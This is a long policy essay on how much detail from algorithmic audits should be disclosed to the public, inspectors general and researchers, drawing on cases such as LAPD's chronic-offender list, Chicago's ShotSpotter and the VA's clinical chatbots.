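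Gaming is a much better reason for secrecy in fraud detection. If a welfare office publishes the exact combination of answers that triggers a check, a dishonest claimant can easily avoid it. This matters even for a poor tool, which might catch one fraud in five while its triggers are secret and none once they are public. Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming hardly matters when a tool already produces many false positives and false negatives, because people who adapt to it are as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one, but this understates the risk for fraud checks.

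The sensitive material is therefore the list of triggers and thresholds, which may appear in the full report as well as in the working papers. A fraudster could not exploit a finding that the tool wrongly flags immigrants twice as often as others. The office could publish that figure and show the triggers only to an inspector general or a vetted researcher.

### Secrecy that benefits the decision-maker

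A company with a bad tool would give both reasons just as readily as a company with a good one. Cofone and Strandburg base their main argument on this, using the economic idea of a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act for it but cannot fully observe what the agent does, so the agent can serve itself instead. A client has this problem with a lawyer, for example.

Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the developers and users of decision tools as its agents. This is easy to accept for a public agency. They argue that private employers and lenders are also agents of the public, because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties to the public, and outsiders cannot see how carefully they carry out those duties.

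The interests of whoever designs or buys a tool can diverge from those of the people it affects, because a careful tool costs more and much of the harm from mistakes falls on other people. A lender that wrongly refuses a student loan loses a little business, but the student may lose an education. Interests diverge again over disclosure, since the company bears the embarrassment, the legal risk and the new competition, while most of the benefit goes to the public. A rational company will therefore overstate the dangers of gaming and the value of its secrets, even if it isn't acting in bad faith.

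Their remedy is to start with information that reveals little about how the tool works. This information, which they call the error profile, is how often the tool denies a benefit to people who deserve it (a false negative, in their terms) and how often it gives one to people who don't (a false positive). They want separate figures for each social group, because a single overall rate could hide a gap between groups, as the pooled hiring ratio did. They would also require disclosure of the distribution of outcomes, such as the share of men and women selected. Applicants can't learn from error rates what to change, and rivals can't learn from them what to build.

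The profile then determines how seriously to take the request for secrecy:

- If a tool makes few errors for any group, there is little reason to suspect its maker, and the claim to commercial secrecy is at its strongest.
- If it makes many errors of both kinds, secrecy protects hardly any useful innovation, and disclosure might help a competitor build something better.
- In between, the pattern matters. An excess of one kind of error may be justified, since wrongly denying a family food stamps is probably worse than wrongly granting them. But the decision-maker should have to explain it, and should have even more to explain when the errors fall unevenly on different groups.

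Strong disparities between groups, or far more of one kind of error than the other, would require the decision-maker to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. Disclosure would proceed in stages, and an authority could send the most sensitive details to an auditor, an expert agency or a court rather than the public. Cofone and Strandburg also doubt the sincerity of a designer who refuses disclosure for fear of gaming when its tool already gives out many undeserved benefits, the same error that gaming would produce.

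### Who measures the errors?

The argument depends on an error profile, which Cofone and Strandburg would have the developer calculate. They reason that developers have the data and are in the best position to estimate errors. But according to the same argument, readers shouldn't trust developers. IBM's own figure for its error rate on darker-skinned women was about a fifth of the rate measured in the follow-up to Gender Shades, and a regulator who saw only IBM's figure might have been satisfied.

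In hiring, half of the profile is also very hard to measure. The tool rejected 310 of the 500 women who wanted office jobs, and nobody will find out how many would have done well, because they never worked there. The employer could compare the tool's choices with its past decisions, but those may carry the same bias. Amazon built a CV-screening tool from its historical hiring data, found that it disadvantaged women and scrapped it. If Amazon had treated its past hiring decisions as the right answers, the tool could have looked accurate.

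Cofone and Strandburg anticipate some of this. They want developers to publish their methods along with the results, and they would treat a company's failure to produce any error profile as a warning sign. Where nobody knows the right answers, they would use outcomes by group, which an auditor can count without judging who deserved what. This half of the proposal is stronger, but the hypothetical employer could still report the pooled ratio of 0.86 or leave out 100 women with incomplete records. Someone other than the employer should therefore choose the groupings and handle the missing data.

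A lopsided profile can also arise without any self-serving design. Suppose a tool rates applicants from two groups of 1,000 people each as "strong" or "weak" and selects the strong ones, and each rating means the same thing for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated strong | 500 | 200 |
| Strong applicants who would do the job well | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Weak applicants who would do the job well | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
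| Good applicants whom the tool rejects | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The tool rejects good applicants from group B more than twice as often, although its ratings are equally reliable for both groups. The developer of COMPAS made a similar defense of its risk scores. The difference arises because the tool is imperfect and the groups contain different shares of good applicants, which is common. The presumption would therefore apply to many honest developers. This is less serious because the penalty is a duty to explain rather than a finding of discrimination. Still, a lopsided profile is better evidence that a tool needs explaining than that its developer is hiding something.

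Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about what private companies owe the public. In the United States, the disagreement has grown since the Justice Department's June opinion on unequal effects. A company could reply that it owes the public no explanation for a gap that the federal government no longer treats as unlawful. The case for disclosure would then have to rest on private lawsuits, state law or the applicants' own interest in knowing.

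### Security

An attacker can learn where to look from a report that describes an unrepaired fault. The auditor's test records are riskier because they may contain the exact input that defeats a fraud filter or bypasses an AI model's safeguards. The danger is greatest when many organisations use the same system and some will be slow to repair it.

Most findings about unfair treatment carry no such risk. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a hiring tool selects too few women. Security is a reason to withhold details of how to exploit a fault, but not the fault's existence or severity, unless naming the fault is enough to show how to exploit it. A blanket objection on security grounds deserves suspicion. Spain's Supreme Court rejected one when it ordered the release of the source code of BOSCO, the software that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount.

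The reason also usually expires once the company has repaired the fault and its customers have installed the repair, because the details are then mainly useful to other engineers. Gender Shades also warned the companies privately before naming them, though for a different purpose. A fixed publication date is important because a company that could keep the details secret until it had repaired the fault would have a reason to delay.

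Some audit material remains dangerous even after the flaw is fixed. If an auditor tests whether an AI model will help someone make a weapon, the prompts that worked might also work on a competitor's model, and the answers might themselves be hazardous. There is a good case for never publishing the prompts or the answers, though an official with the right clearance could still check that the test took place and that its result supports the auditor's conclusion.

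### Privacy of people in the data

The invented employer's file contains the work histories of 2,000 job applicants who never agreed to take part in an audit. A welfare or policing file would contain more sensitive facts. Removing names may not protect the applicants, because a former colleague could recognise someone from her age, town and last two jobs.

Privacy mainly concerns the applicant records, but detailed tables can also expose people. Suppose the auditor breaks down the office figures by sex, ethnicity, age and location, and one cell contains a single applicant, whom the tool rejected. Anyone who recognizes her from those details learns that she applied and was rejected. The auditor can merge small groups to avoid this, but merging can hide a problem that affects only a few people.

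Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding detail than commercial secrecy because, at least in principle, the audited body is protecting other people rather than itself. But the company still makes the claim on their behalf, and they might prefer an investigation. These interests can conflict, as they did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer could verify her explanation only if she also received a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule over a whole year, and most of those scores would have been other people's. The ruling lets an authority or court examine them and decide how much the customer should see.

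The same approach works for audits. A researcher can, for example, work in a secure room to test whether the certificate explains the gap between men and women, without taking a copy of the records. Journalists rarely need the whole file either, and they can ask individual applicants for permission to tell their stories.

### Candour

An organization that expects audit findings to be used in court has a reason to ask for fewer of them. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the full report gives a ratio of 0.63 for office jobs, a rejected woman's lawyer will want the report, along with the auditor's notes and drafts. The next year, the employer may commission only the pooled figure. It could also hire the auditor through its lawyers and claim that the report is privileged, which would mean the other side has no right to see it.

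The concern is realistic. HireVue narrowed its audit, although it may have had reasons other than lawsuits. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court recognised that companies may need to be assured of confidentiality before they cooperate with federal programmes and supply useful information.

The argument is much weaker when the law requires the audit and fixes its scope, because the employer cannot respond by commissioning a narrower one. The federal appeals court in Washington once drew a similar distinction, giving more protection to information that companies supplied voluntarily than to information that the government required. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because it saw no persuasive reason to give one word in the statute two different meanings. The distinction still makes sense as a guide to policy.

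Keeping the report from the public is a poor way to protect an employer from a lawsuit, since a plaintiff can demand an unpublished report too. She may have difficulty getting it, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) find that claims of trade secrecy, contractual obligations and user privacy increasingly restrict access to evidence in disputes about AI. But courts often order disclosure under a protective order, which can limit the documents to the other side's lawyers and experts, so a detailed finding could decide a case without a journalist seeing it.

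To encourage franker voluntary audits, lawmakers could limit the use of the findings in court, provided the company disclosed and fixed the faults. But the rejected woman would then lose some of her best evidence.

The case for withholding is strongest for auditors' drafts, because auditors who expect every early guess to appear in the newspaper will write fewer of them down. But drafts can also show that the audited body pressed the auditor to soften a conclusion, so some official should be able to read them.

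### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. American courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. If a law compels other kinds of speech because of their content, it usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

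California met this problem with a 2022 law on large social media companies. Twice a year, each company had to tell the state's attorney general whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged in each category and what it had done about them. Courts could impose penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X (formerly Twitter) sued, but a district court refused to suspend the law.

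The Ninth Circuit overturned that refusal in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, because they would make a company reveal its opinions on politically charged questions. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny. The court thought the state had less intrusive options, such as requiring a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them, but declined to say whether that would be lawful.

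The court ruled against the statistics requirement as well as the definitions, so a law that asks for numbers can also be blocked. It objected because California had chosen contentious categories and required companies to report in those terms. The court contrasted this with a Texas law that asked for general statistics on moderation and a Florida law on companies' standards and rule changes. It did not decide whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and describe how they enforced them. The ruling was preliminary, and the court sent the case back to the district court to decide how much of the rest of the law could remain in force.

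Applied to audits, this reasoning separates facts from opinions rather than summaries from details. A law that requires an employer to publish selection rates by sex looks closer to the permitted kind. A law that requires an AI company to state which of its model's answers count as misinformation looks closer to California's. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by having a public body publish its own findings. When the workplace safety agency OSHA names a factory in a press release, for example, nobody has forced the factory to say anything.

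### Ranking the six reasons

The table starts with the reason that justifies withholding the most detail.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Individual records and figures for very small groups | Everyone except the person concerned and readers under strict conditions | Indefinitely |
| Security | Instructions for exploiting a fault | Everyone who is not repairing or checking it | Until the repair, or longer if the material is dangerous elsewhere |
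| Trade secrets | Code, weights and score files of commercial tools | Competitors, and so in practice the public | Until the developer has had time to recoup its investment |
| Gaming | Triggers and thresholds that people can cheaply get around | The people whom the tool judges, and so in practice the public | While the tool uses them |
| Candour | Drafts and notes, mainly from voluntary audits | The public, and opponents in court only if lawmakers accept the cost | Depends on the bargain |
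| Compelled speech | Opinions that a US law would force a company to express | Whoever would receive the forced statement | As long as the law demands an opinion |

Privacy is the strongest reason for withholding detail because it can apply to the whole file of records and never expires. Security justifies withholding less, but a mistake could do far more harm. Protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming rank lower because companies invoke them much more widely than the risk warrants. None of the six reasons justifies hiding selection rates for reasonably large groups, and error rates are nearly as safe to publish.

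Security, trade secrets and gaming are all concerns about readers who might misuse the detail, and anything released to the general public reaches those readers too. An inspector general who can keep a secret is therefore the easiest of the three main candidates to accommodate, followed by a vetted researcher who accepts conditions. A journalist is the hardest to accommodate because the job is to inform the public.

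## What should inspectors general and other public auditors be able to see?

A US inspector general already has a legal right to nearly everything in the agency's files, including material the agency may lawfully keep from the public. The *IG Act* of 1978 set up inspector general offices inside federal departments to audit them and investigate fraud and waste. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent. Each reports to the head of the department, but the head may not stop an audit or block a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. A few departments, including Defense and Justice, have exceptions for sensitive matters. Many American cities also have inspectors general, whose powers come from local law.

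An inspector general can read audits that other people have done. Suppose a federal agency bought the invented employer's hiring tool and published only the pooled impact ratio. The inspector general could ask the agency for the full report, find the gap in office jobs, and go through the agency's applicant records to learn what happened to the 100 missing women. Inspectors general can also start their own audits when nobody else has examined a system, as those in Los Angeles and Chicago and at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have done.

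### Records, subpoenas and a dispute over access

The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to "all records", but agencies later contested what that meant. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers objected to handing over grand jury, wiretap and credit information that the Justice Department's inspector general had routinely received. Federal News Network quotes Michael Horowitz, then the inspector general, complaining that no law or policy had changed, only the FBI's legal position. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act* that the Justice Department and other agencies also began vetting and redacting sensitive documents before their inspectors general could read them.

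In July 2015 the Justice Department's legal office issued an opinion siding with the FBI. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015) pointed out that the inspector general would now need the department's permission to see important files. The department could therefore decide what the inspector general read when investigating it. Horowitz (2015) told senators that the opinion threatened the independence of every inspector general.

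Congress settled most of the dispute in December 2016 with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. The Justice Department now prints the new wording in a note to its 2015 opinion. The Act gives inspectors general timely access to all materials available to the agency that relate to its programmes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An agency can refuse only if an act of Congress expressly mentions the inspector general and limits the office's access. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the attorney general still decides on access to grand jury material through a separate procedure.

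The list of materials includes "audits" and "reviews", so an agency that holds a vendor's full algorithmic audit report has to give it to its inspector general. A general trade secrets law doesn't mention inspectors general, so the agency can't use it to withhold the report. Nor can the agency rely on a promise of confidentiality in the vendor's contract.

The right covers only what is available to the agency, though, and a vendor may have shown the agency a summary and kept the rest. The inspector general needs a subpoena to get the remaining material. The U.S. Code lets the office demand documents and data from outsiders, and a federal court can enforce the demand if the vendor refuses. The office cannot use this power to make people answer questions. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) recommended a bill to add a power to compel testimony,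 but the bill did not become law.

| Who holds the audit material | How a federal inspector general can get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Direct access | Another statute expressly limits the office's access, or the material comes from a grand jury |
| A contractor | A subpoena or an audit clause in the contract | The contractor contests the demand or never kept the records |
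| A company with no link to the agency's programmes | No general route | The office has no jurisdiction |

### Private companies and missing contract clauses

Most employers, and most of what AI developers do, fall in the last row. An inspector general's powers cover the programmes and operations of one agency. The EEOC's inspector general can examine how well the EEOC handles complaints about hiring tools, but cannot audit a private employer's tool. If a frontier developer sells a model to the VA, the VA's inspector general can ask about the model's use in veterans' hospitals, but has no general authority to examine how the developer trains its next model. Lawmakers who want an official to see audits outside an inspector general's authority have to name someone else, as Illinois has done with its attorney general.

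Even when an inspector general can subpoena a contractor, good contract terms work better. A subpoena can obtain only records that exist, and without such terms the vendor may have thrown away the working papers. A subpoena also doesn't make the vendor log each decision, preserve the version of the software that made it, or run a new test on the auditor's data. An agency that wants its inspector general to be able to check a tool should therefore require all three in the contract, and should require the vendor to impose them on its subcontractors.

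The office also needs people who can use what it receives. A financial auditor can check whether an agency followed its testing policy, but may need a statistician to determine whether missing applicants change an impact ratio, and an engineer to rerun a model. In the three cases that follow, auditors relied mainly on ordinary agency records and interviews, which produced important findings but left some technical questions unanswered.

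### "Chronic offenders" in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles case began when the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, published a critical report on predictive policing in May 2018 and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. In August the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the police department, told its inspector general to examine three data programmes.

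The most contentious strategy was a list of "chronic offenders", part of a programme called Operation LASER. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, sets out how the list worked. Police analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and any violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The 12 highest scorers in each police area went on its list, and officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicles.

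In 2017 the department began giving five points for each recent violent crime arrest and five for each recent incident involving a gun. As the rules were written, a single arrest for armed robbery could earn points under both headings. A summary describing the programme only as targeting violent repeat offenders would not have shown this overlap. The department's documents also did not define a "quality police contact". Staff told the inspector general that it meant an interview card for an incident involving a gun, so the office needed access to the people who ran the system as well as to its files.

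The inspector general analysed the department's database and visited police areas. Selection and record-keeping varied considerably between areas, and nobody at the centre was supervising them properly. Most people on the list had few or no contacts with the police, and officers often reported that they couldn't find them. The database recorded some arrests and stops, but the inspector general could not clearly connect most of these to the programme.

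The results were less clear for the programmes that sent officers to particular places, including PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur. Targeted crime had generally fallen as police presence rose, but the pattern was mixed across individual areas and quarters. The office also found discrepancies between automatic and manual records of officers' time and warned against drawing strong conclusions.

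Police chief Michel Moore then announced the end of the list in a memo. Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* describes the memo as a response to the audit. The department also said it would rework its strategies for high-crime areas, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Changes to PredPol came seven months after the inspector general's report, according to Government Technology's *LAPD Changing Data-Driven Program for Crime Prediction*.

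Campaigners deserve some of the credit. After a public meeting in July 2018, before the inspector general's review began, the department told its areas to stop adding data to the list. But the campaigners had no access to the database. The inspector general had access and could show that the programme was badly run by the department's own standards, which is harder for a police chief to dismiss than an objection to predictive policing in general.

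### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunshots. An algorithm flags a suspicious noise, a company employee listens to the recording, and the police go to the location if the employee confirms a gunshot. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for the system in 2018.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 confirmed alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021. The office examined how police had recorded the outcomes and matched the alerts to reports of people officers had stopped.

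The police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of the alerts, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun crime. The office reported this as 9.1% of all responses. Leaving out the alerts with no recorded outcome would make it 10.9%. The conclusion that alerts rarely produced such evidence holds either way, and readers can check this only because the office published the counts.

Of the alerts, 1,056 (2.1%) matched at least one documented stop. A keyword search found another 1,366 stops that might be connected with ShotSpotter. The office read a sample and found many in which officers mentioned how often alerts occurred in the neighbourhood, rather than a particular alert. The office took this as evidence that the system had changed how some officers viewed people in those areas. It could not have found this in a table of error rates, because the evidence was in the officers' written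 accounts.

These figures do not measure how often ShotSpotter mistook a firework for a gun, because a shooter may leave before the police arrive and the police may find no casing or witness. To measure the system's accuracy, an auditor would want the recordings, the algorithm's output and the employees' decisions, along with an independent way to establish what the noise was. The office based its technical description mainly on public records and listed the points those records left unclear as possible topics for later study.

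The inspector general made no recommendations and could not have enforced any. According to coverage on the 1619 Education website, the office can issue subpoenas but cannot change or end a city programme. The report also came out too late to influence the contract's renewal, because the city had extended the contract eight months earlier, in December 2020, for a term that ran to August 2023. In an Associated Press story, *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, Babwin (2021) called the report scathing, so the findings at least reached a national audience. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, under a mayor who had campaigned against it.

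### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The VA runs a large public hospital system and gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes what happened when clinicians started using the chatbots for medical records.

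The office began work in October 2025. Its staff interviewed VA leaders, read internal messages and minutes, and examined an application where employees shared the prompts they gave the chatbots. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA had classed another tool that drafts notes, Ambient AI Scribe, as "high-impact", which triggered safeguards such as testing before use and continued monitoring. It had not classed the chatbots that way, although staff were using them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

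The office then searched VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't identify which records a chatbot had helped to write. For the same reasons, an outsider who obtained every safety report would have learned nothing about the chatbots' errors.

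The inspector general did not measure the chatbots' error rate either. The office relied on an outside study of AI-written clinical text, in which 1.5% of the output was fabricated, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Those figures came from a different system, so VA still needed to test its own. (The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents, and say they checked its output against the originals.)

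The VA Office of Inspector General warned the department about a potential risk to patients before it finished its review. In January, three months after the review began, it published a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA then brought its patient safety centre into a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The full report followed in June with three recommendations. VA accepted two outright and accepted "in principle" the other, which asked it to define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible and who oversees them. News coverage, including Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), reported that VA had not classified the chatbots as high-impact.

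### The removals of January 2025

An official who can see everything is less useful if the people they examine can remove them. On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight sued, including the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

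The president may remove an inspector general, but the law requires him to notify Congress 30 days beforehand and give substantive, case-specific reasons. The eight inspectors general who sued argued that he had done neither. The government replied that the law did not require him to wait 30 days, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025).

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general he had removed. She reasoned that he could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that justified an order. She left other remedies undecided until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

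The Supreme Court decided that case for the president in June 2026, six to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can no longer limit a president's grounds for dismissing those commissioners. The ruling doesn't directly settle the inspectors general's case, because their statute requires notice and reasons for a dismissal but doesn't limit the grounds. But the ruling makes stronger protection for them look legally risky. In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for a decision on the remaining claims.

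It is hard to know how much the removals have weakened oversight of algorithms. The VA review is encouraging because the office began it nearly nine months after losing its inspector general and still criticised the department. But one critical report doesn't show which subjects other offices decided to avoid.

### The Dutch alternative

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, examines the whole central government and reports to parliament. Its board members hold office until a set retirement age, so a new government cannot replace them just because priorities have changed.

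For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems from different public bodies against a framework it had published the year before. The framework covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, security and ethics. Three systems met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks ranging from poor control over how the algorithm performed to bias and unauthorised access to data.

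Because the Court applied the same criteria to every system, a member of parliament could compare a police algorithm with a benefits algorithm. American inspectors general mostly look at one agency each, and their methods differ, so nobody could rank the Los Angeles, Chicago and VA systems from their reports. The nearest American equivalent to the Court is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some states also have an auditor who can review local governments, as New York's State Comptroller did with New York City's hiring audit law.

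Nine systems are a small sample, and the Court later tried to count all the systems in central government. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and had entered only about 5% in the government's public register of algorithms. A journalist or researcher who relied on the register would not have known that most of these systems existed. The Court found out about them because it could ask every ministry, though it depended on the ministries for complete answers.

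### What these offices publish

Federal inspectors general have to publish more than most private auditors. Under the U.S. Code, an office must post any document with a final recommendation online within three days of sending it to the head of its agency. The same provision doesn't allow an office to disclose anything that another law keeps secret. An inspector general can therefore read a vendor's scoring formula and publish a finding about it without publishing the formula.

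The amount auditors release varies with the subject. The Los Angeles office published the scoring criteria, a sample of the letter police sent to people on the list, and totals from the database. Publishing the criteria carried little risk of gaming, since few people could lower their score without being arrested less often. The VA office published counts of prompts but withheld confidential patient information, as the law requires, and some of its footnotes refer to an internal site that the public can't open. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), which oversees the US military, listed a report in July on clearing and repairing airfields in the Pacific but stated that no redacted version was available, so the public got little more than a title.

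Auditors' working papers seldom become public. Anyone who wants to rerun the Chicago analysis has to request the individual alerts and stop reports from the city.

### Everything, but not exclusively

Inspectors general and other public auditors should be able to see the full report, the working papers and the underlying records for any system their own government uses, and to interview the people who run it. The reasons for withholding detail from the public are much weaker for these offices, because federal employees who leak a company's trade secrets can go to prison and inspectors general don't sell competing products. An inspector general can also demand documents if a request fails, and must report to Congress twice a year, so a serious finding can reach Congress even if the agency would prefer to suppress it.

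Individual records may call for caution, because a president can replace an inspector general with a loyal one, who would then have access to files on everyone whom a benefits or policing algorithm had scored. The sensible precaution is to let inspectors analyse those records on the agency's own systems, with a log of who opened what, and take copies only when an investigation needs them. Inspectors still wouldn't need the agency's permission for each request; that requirement was the fault in the arrangement that Congress ended in 2016.

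The stronger objection is to making these offices the only outsiders who see detailed audit results. The Chicago report came out after the city had extended the contract. Los Angeles police had used LASER since 2011, but the inspector general examined it only after campaigners forced the subject onto the commission's agenda. These offices also have no jurisdiction over a private employer's hiring tool. An inspector general chooses which questions to ask, and a researcher with the same records might ask both whether the agency followed its own rules and whether the system worked.

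## What should researchers be able to see, and on what conditions?

Researchers can rerun an auditor's analysis, try a method the auditor didn't use and compare systems that belong to different organisations. An inspector general usually examines one agency and a hired auditor one client, so they have fewer chances to make such comparisons. Researchers can also help fix the systems they study. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital to audit a model that assigned patients to health programmes. They found racial discrimination in the model and corrected it.

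This work requires data as well as conclusions. In the hiring example, researchers would need the applicant records to tell whether the bookkeeping certificate explained the gap. ProPublica could test COMPAS because it had obtained individual records through a public records request. Some researchers suspect that those records lacked part of the information the tool used, which may have altered the results. Zaccour and colleagues blame much of the dispute over COMPAS on this kind of poor access. Better data would have settled some of the argument, but not which definition of fairness to use.

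### What trimmed data does to a measured gap

Organisations that agree to share records often leave out people or columns first, or replace real records with artificial ones. Zaccour and colleagues measured how much this harms audits by simulating audits of two prediction tools they had built. One tool predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people. The other predicted which low-income people in New York State had public health insurance, using 221,702 survey records. The simulated auditor looked for racial gaps in each tool's predictions.

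The researchers trained each tool on 70% of the records and audited it on the remaining 30%, repeating this over 100 random splits. The audits of complete records gave them a benchmark range for the true gap. They then degraded the records and counted how many new estimates still fell within that range. They also made a version of each case with a large racial gap, to see whether degraded records could hide it.

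The auditor had one of three levels of access:

- group totals only, meaning how many people in each group the tool had classified rightly and wrongly
- individual records, with the tool's predictions or a way to obtain them
- individual records without the predictions, so that the auditor had to build a copy of the tool and audit the copy

The table gives results for the first two levels. The ranges cover both tools, with small and large racial gaps.

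| What the auditor receives | Estimates within the benchmark range | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals with moderate random noise, full sample | 100% | None |
| Real records for 30% of the people | 64% to 72% | Gap too large or too small |
| Real records without six of the tool's inputs | Under 1% to 92% | Large gaps look smaller |
| Real records with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% to 73% | Large gaps look smaller, and fair tools look unfair |
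| Artificial records | Under 1% to 7% | Gaps shrink or vanish |

Group totals were the most reliable. The noise comes from differential privacy, which slightly alters published figures so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. At the setting in the table, it changes each count by two people on average. It might turn the invented employer's 190 women and 300 men in office jobs into 188 and 302, which would barely change the impact ratio, from 0.63 to 0.62. With only 1,000 records, estimates strayed from the benchmark much more often, but even so the auditor would rarely have reached the wrong conclusion.

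Group totals can be enough to prove a case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared group totals from the tax authority's childcare benefit algorithm, without seeing individual records or querying the model. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But researchers can't use totals to explain a gap between groups, or to compare groups that nobody chose to count.

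Researchers can ask more questions with individual records, but they can also make more mistakes. The parole tool labelled Black people as future reoffenders about seven percentage points more often than white people. Yet more than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000, and 25% of those from samples of 500, wrongly suggested that white people were worse off. A gap as large as the employer's 22 points for office jobs would almost never reverse, so small samples are mainly a problem for moderate gaps.

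If an auditor has to run the tool on incomplete records, the missing inputs distort the result. Removing columns does not change the measured gap if the organisation also supplies the tool's original decisions, so a researcher should ask for those decisions. The missing columns may still matter when the researcher tries to explain the gap.

Synthetic data did worst. These are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones without describing any real person, and some consultancies present them as a safe substitute in audits. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment whether the real gap was large or small. Data from three others showed some of the gap but understated it. An employer that gave researchers only synthetic applicant records could look open while hiding a disparity, perhaps without meaning to.

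An auditor who had to build a copy of the tool did about as well as one who had the tool's predictions, when both had the same number of records for the final test. But building the copy also requires records, and for the parole tool, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get reliable estimates. The auditor must also know how the organisation built the original.

These simulations were easier than many real audits because the tools gave yes-or-no answers, the auditor compared only two groups, and the records contained the right answers. Even with good data, an auditor needs at least several hundred records for each group, which is hard to get for, say, older Black women applying for one type of job.

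In a plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the same researchers advise taking an alarming finding seriously even if the data was imperfect, because incomplete data tends to hide disparities. This advice is sound for large gaps but less safe for small ones, since their own results include cases where missing values or small samples made a fair tool look biased. They also recommend publishing group statistics as a minimum and giving auditors secure access to real, complete records, and the evidence supports both recommendations.

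### How much access is enough?

Researchers may also want to look inside a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tests when this access is worth having. The team trained small neural networks of different sizes to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see and how many examples it had.

Seeing models' internal workings did little to help auditors measure unequal treatment. The auditors estimated the gap between two groups in the average predictions of 1,650 small models. Among reasonably large auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Seeing the internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is not surprising, because the gap is a property of the models' outputs.

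Internal access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. The auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data it had.

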